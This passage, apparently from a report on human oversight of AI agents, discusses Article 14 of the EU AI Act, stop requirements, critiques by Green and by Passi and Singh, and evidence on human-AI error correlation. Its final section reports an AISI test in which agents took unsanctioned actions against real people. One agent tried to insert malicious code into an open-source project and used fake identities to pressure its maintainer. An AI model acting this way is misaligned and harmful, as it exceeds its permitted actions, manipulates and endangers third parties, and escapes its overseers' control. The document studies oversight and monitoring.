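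Article 14 covers premises 1 to 5 in some form, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't itself require anyone to measure the catch rate. It comes closest to premise 6 in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both can still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred picture. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police, border and asylum work.

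Perez argues that the stop requirement leaves the difficult questions open: who has the authority to halt a system and on what grounds, who answers for the harm if everyone reacts too late, and what a safe state is. The wholesaler would find a safe state hard to define, because halting a mailing halfway would leave some customers with the new prices and others with the old ones. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven.

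### Critics of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues more broadly against such rules because people often cannot do what the rules require of them. Green says the rules also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works.

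The error rates at permission prompts support Green's first point, though Green was writing about government decisions, not agents. Green objects to assuming that oversight works without testing it. A defender of oversight could answer that people did badly because of poor conditions, since a better display raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%, but an agency that had run such an experiment would have the kind of evidence Green asks for. Gaube and colleagues favour human oversight but cite Green in conceding that it may sometimes be beyond human ability. They treat it as one layer of protection that can't address every risk.

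Passi and Singh make a similar criticism of the companies that build agents. They argue that a chance to intervene is useful only if the overseer understands the system, can see its actions clearly and has real control over it. In the products they observed, developers concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users can then become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

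Their evidence comes from fieldwork, so it can't show how often overseers fail. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so that paper is not independent support. But the fieldwork includes an example of oversight that could work. A biologist plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, the biologist knows within seconds that something is wrong with the agent's data. The plot wouldn't reveal labels that had shifted by one video frame, an error that had also occurred in the lab.

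Passi and Singh recommend sharing the responsibility between developers, who would make the agent's work easier to inspect, and employers, who would assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. The company's safety case therefore has to include evidence about the overseer's working conditions as well as the stop button.

### Reasons to keep a person

The main argument for keeping human overseers is that they make different mistakes from AI models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between a group of people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). On 12.7% of all the questions, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

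People can in principle correct many of a model's errors, but the overseer or the software has to know when to trust the person and when to trust the model. No rule for deciding this is available. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources used alone.

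An overseer may also know things that the software doesn't, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request. This helps most with a few important decisions where the person understands the system and has time to think. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That kind of review differs from clicking through prompts in someone else's project, and nobody has published a catch rate for it. If the person can refuse actions that the software allows but can't overrule its refusals, adding the review can't lower the joint catch rate, though it takes time and causes some false stops.

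In July 2026, a person blocked an attack by an AI agent that other safeguards had not stopped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had given them internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

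Most of the premises held for the maintainer, who could read the code and was expected to review it. Nothing would enter the project without approval. The maintainer also worked outside AISI, so a mistake in the test's design didn't affect the review. AISI's own staff were slower. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

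One success can't establish a catch rate, and AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By the time it resumed most of its testing, it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
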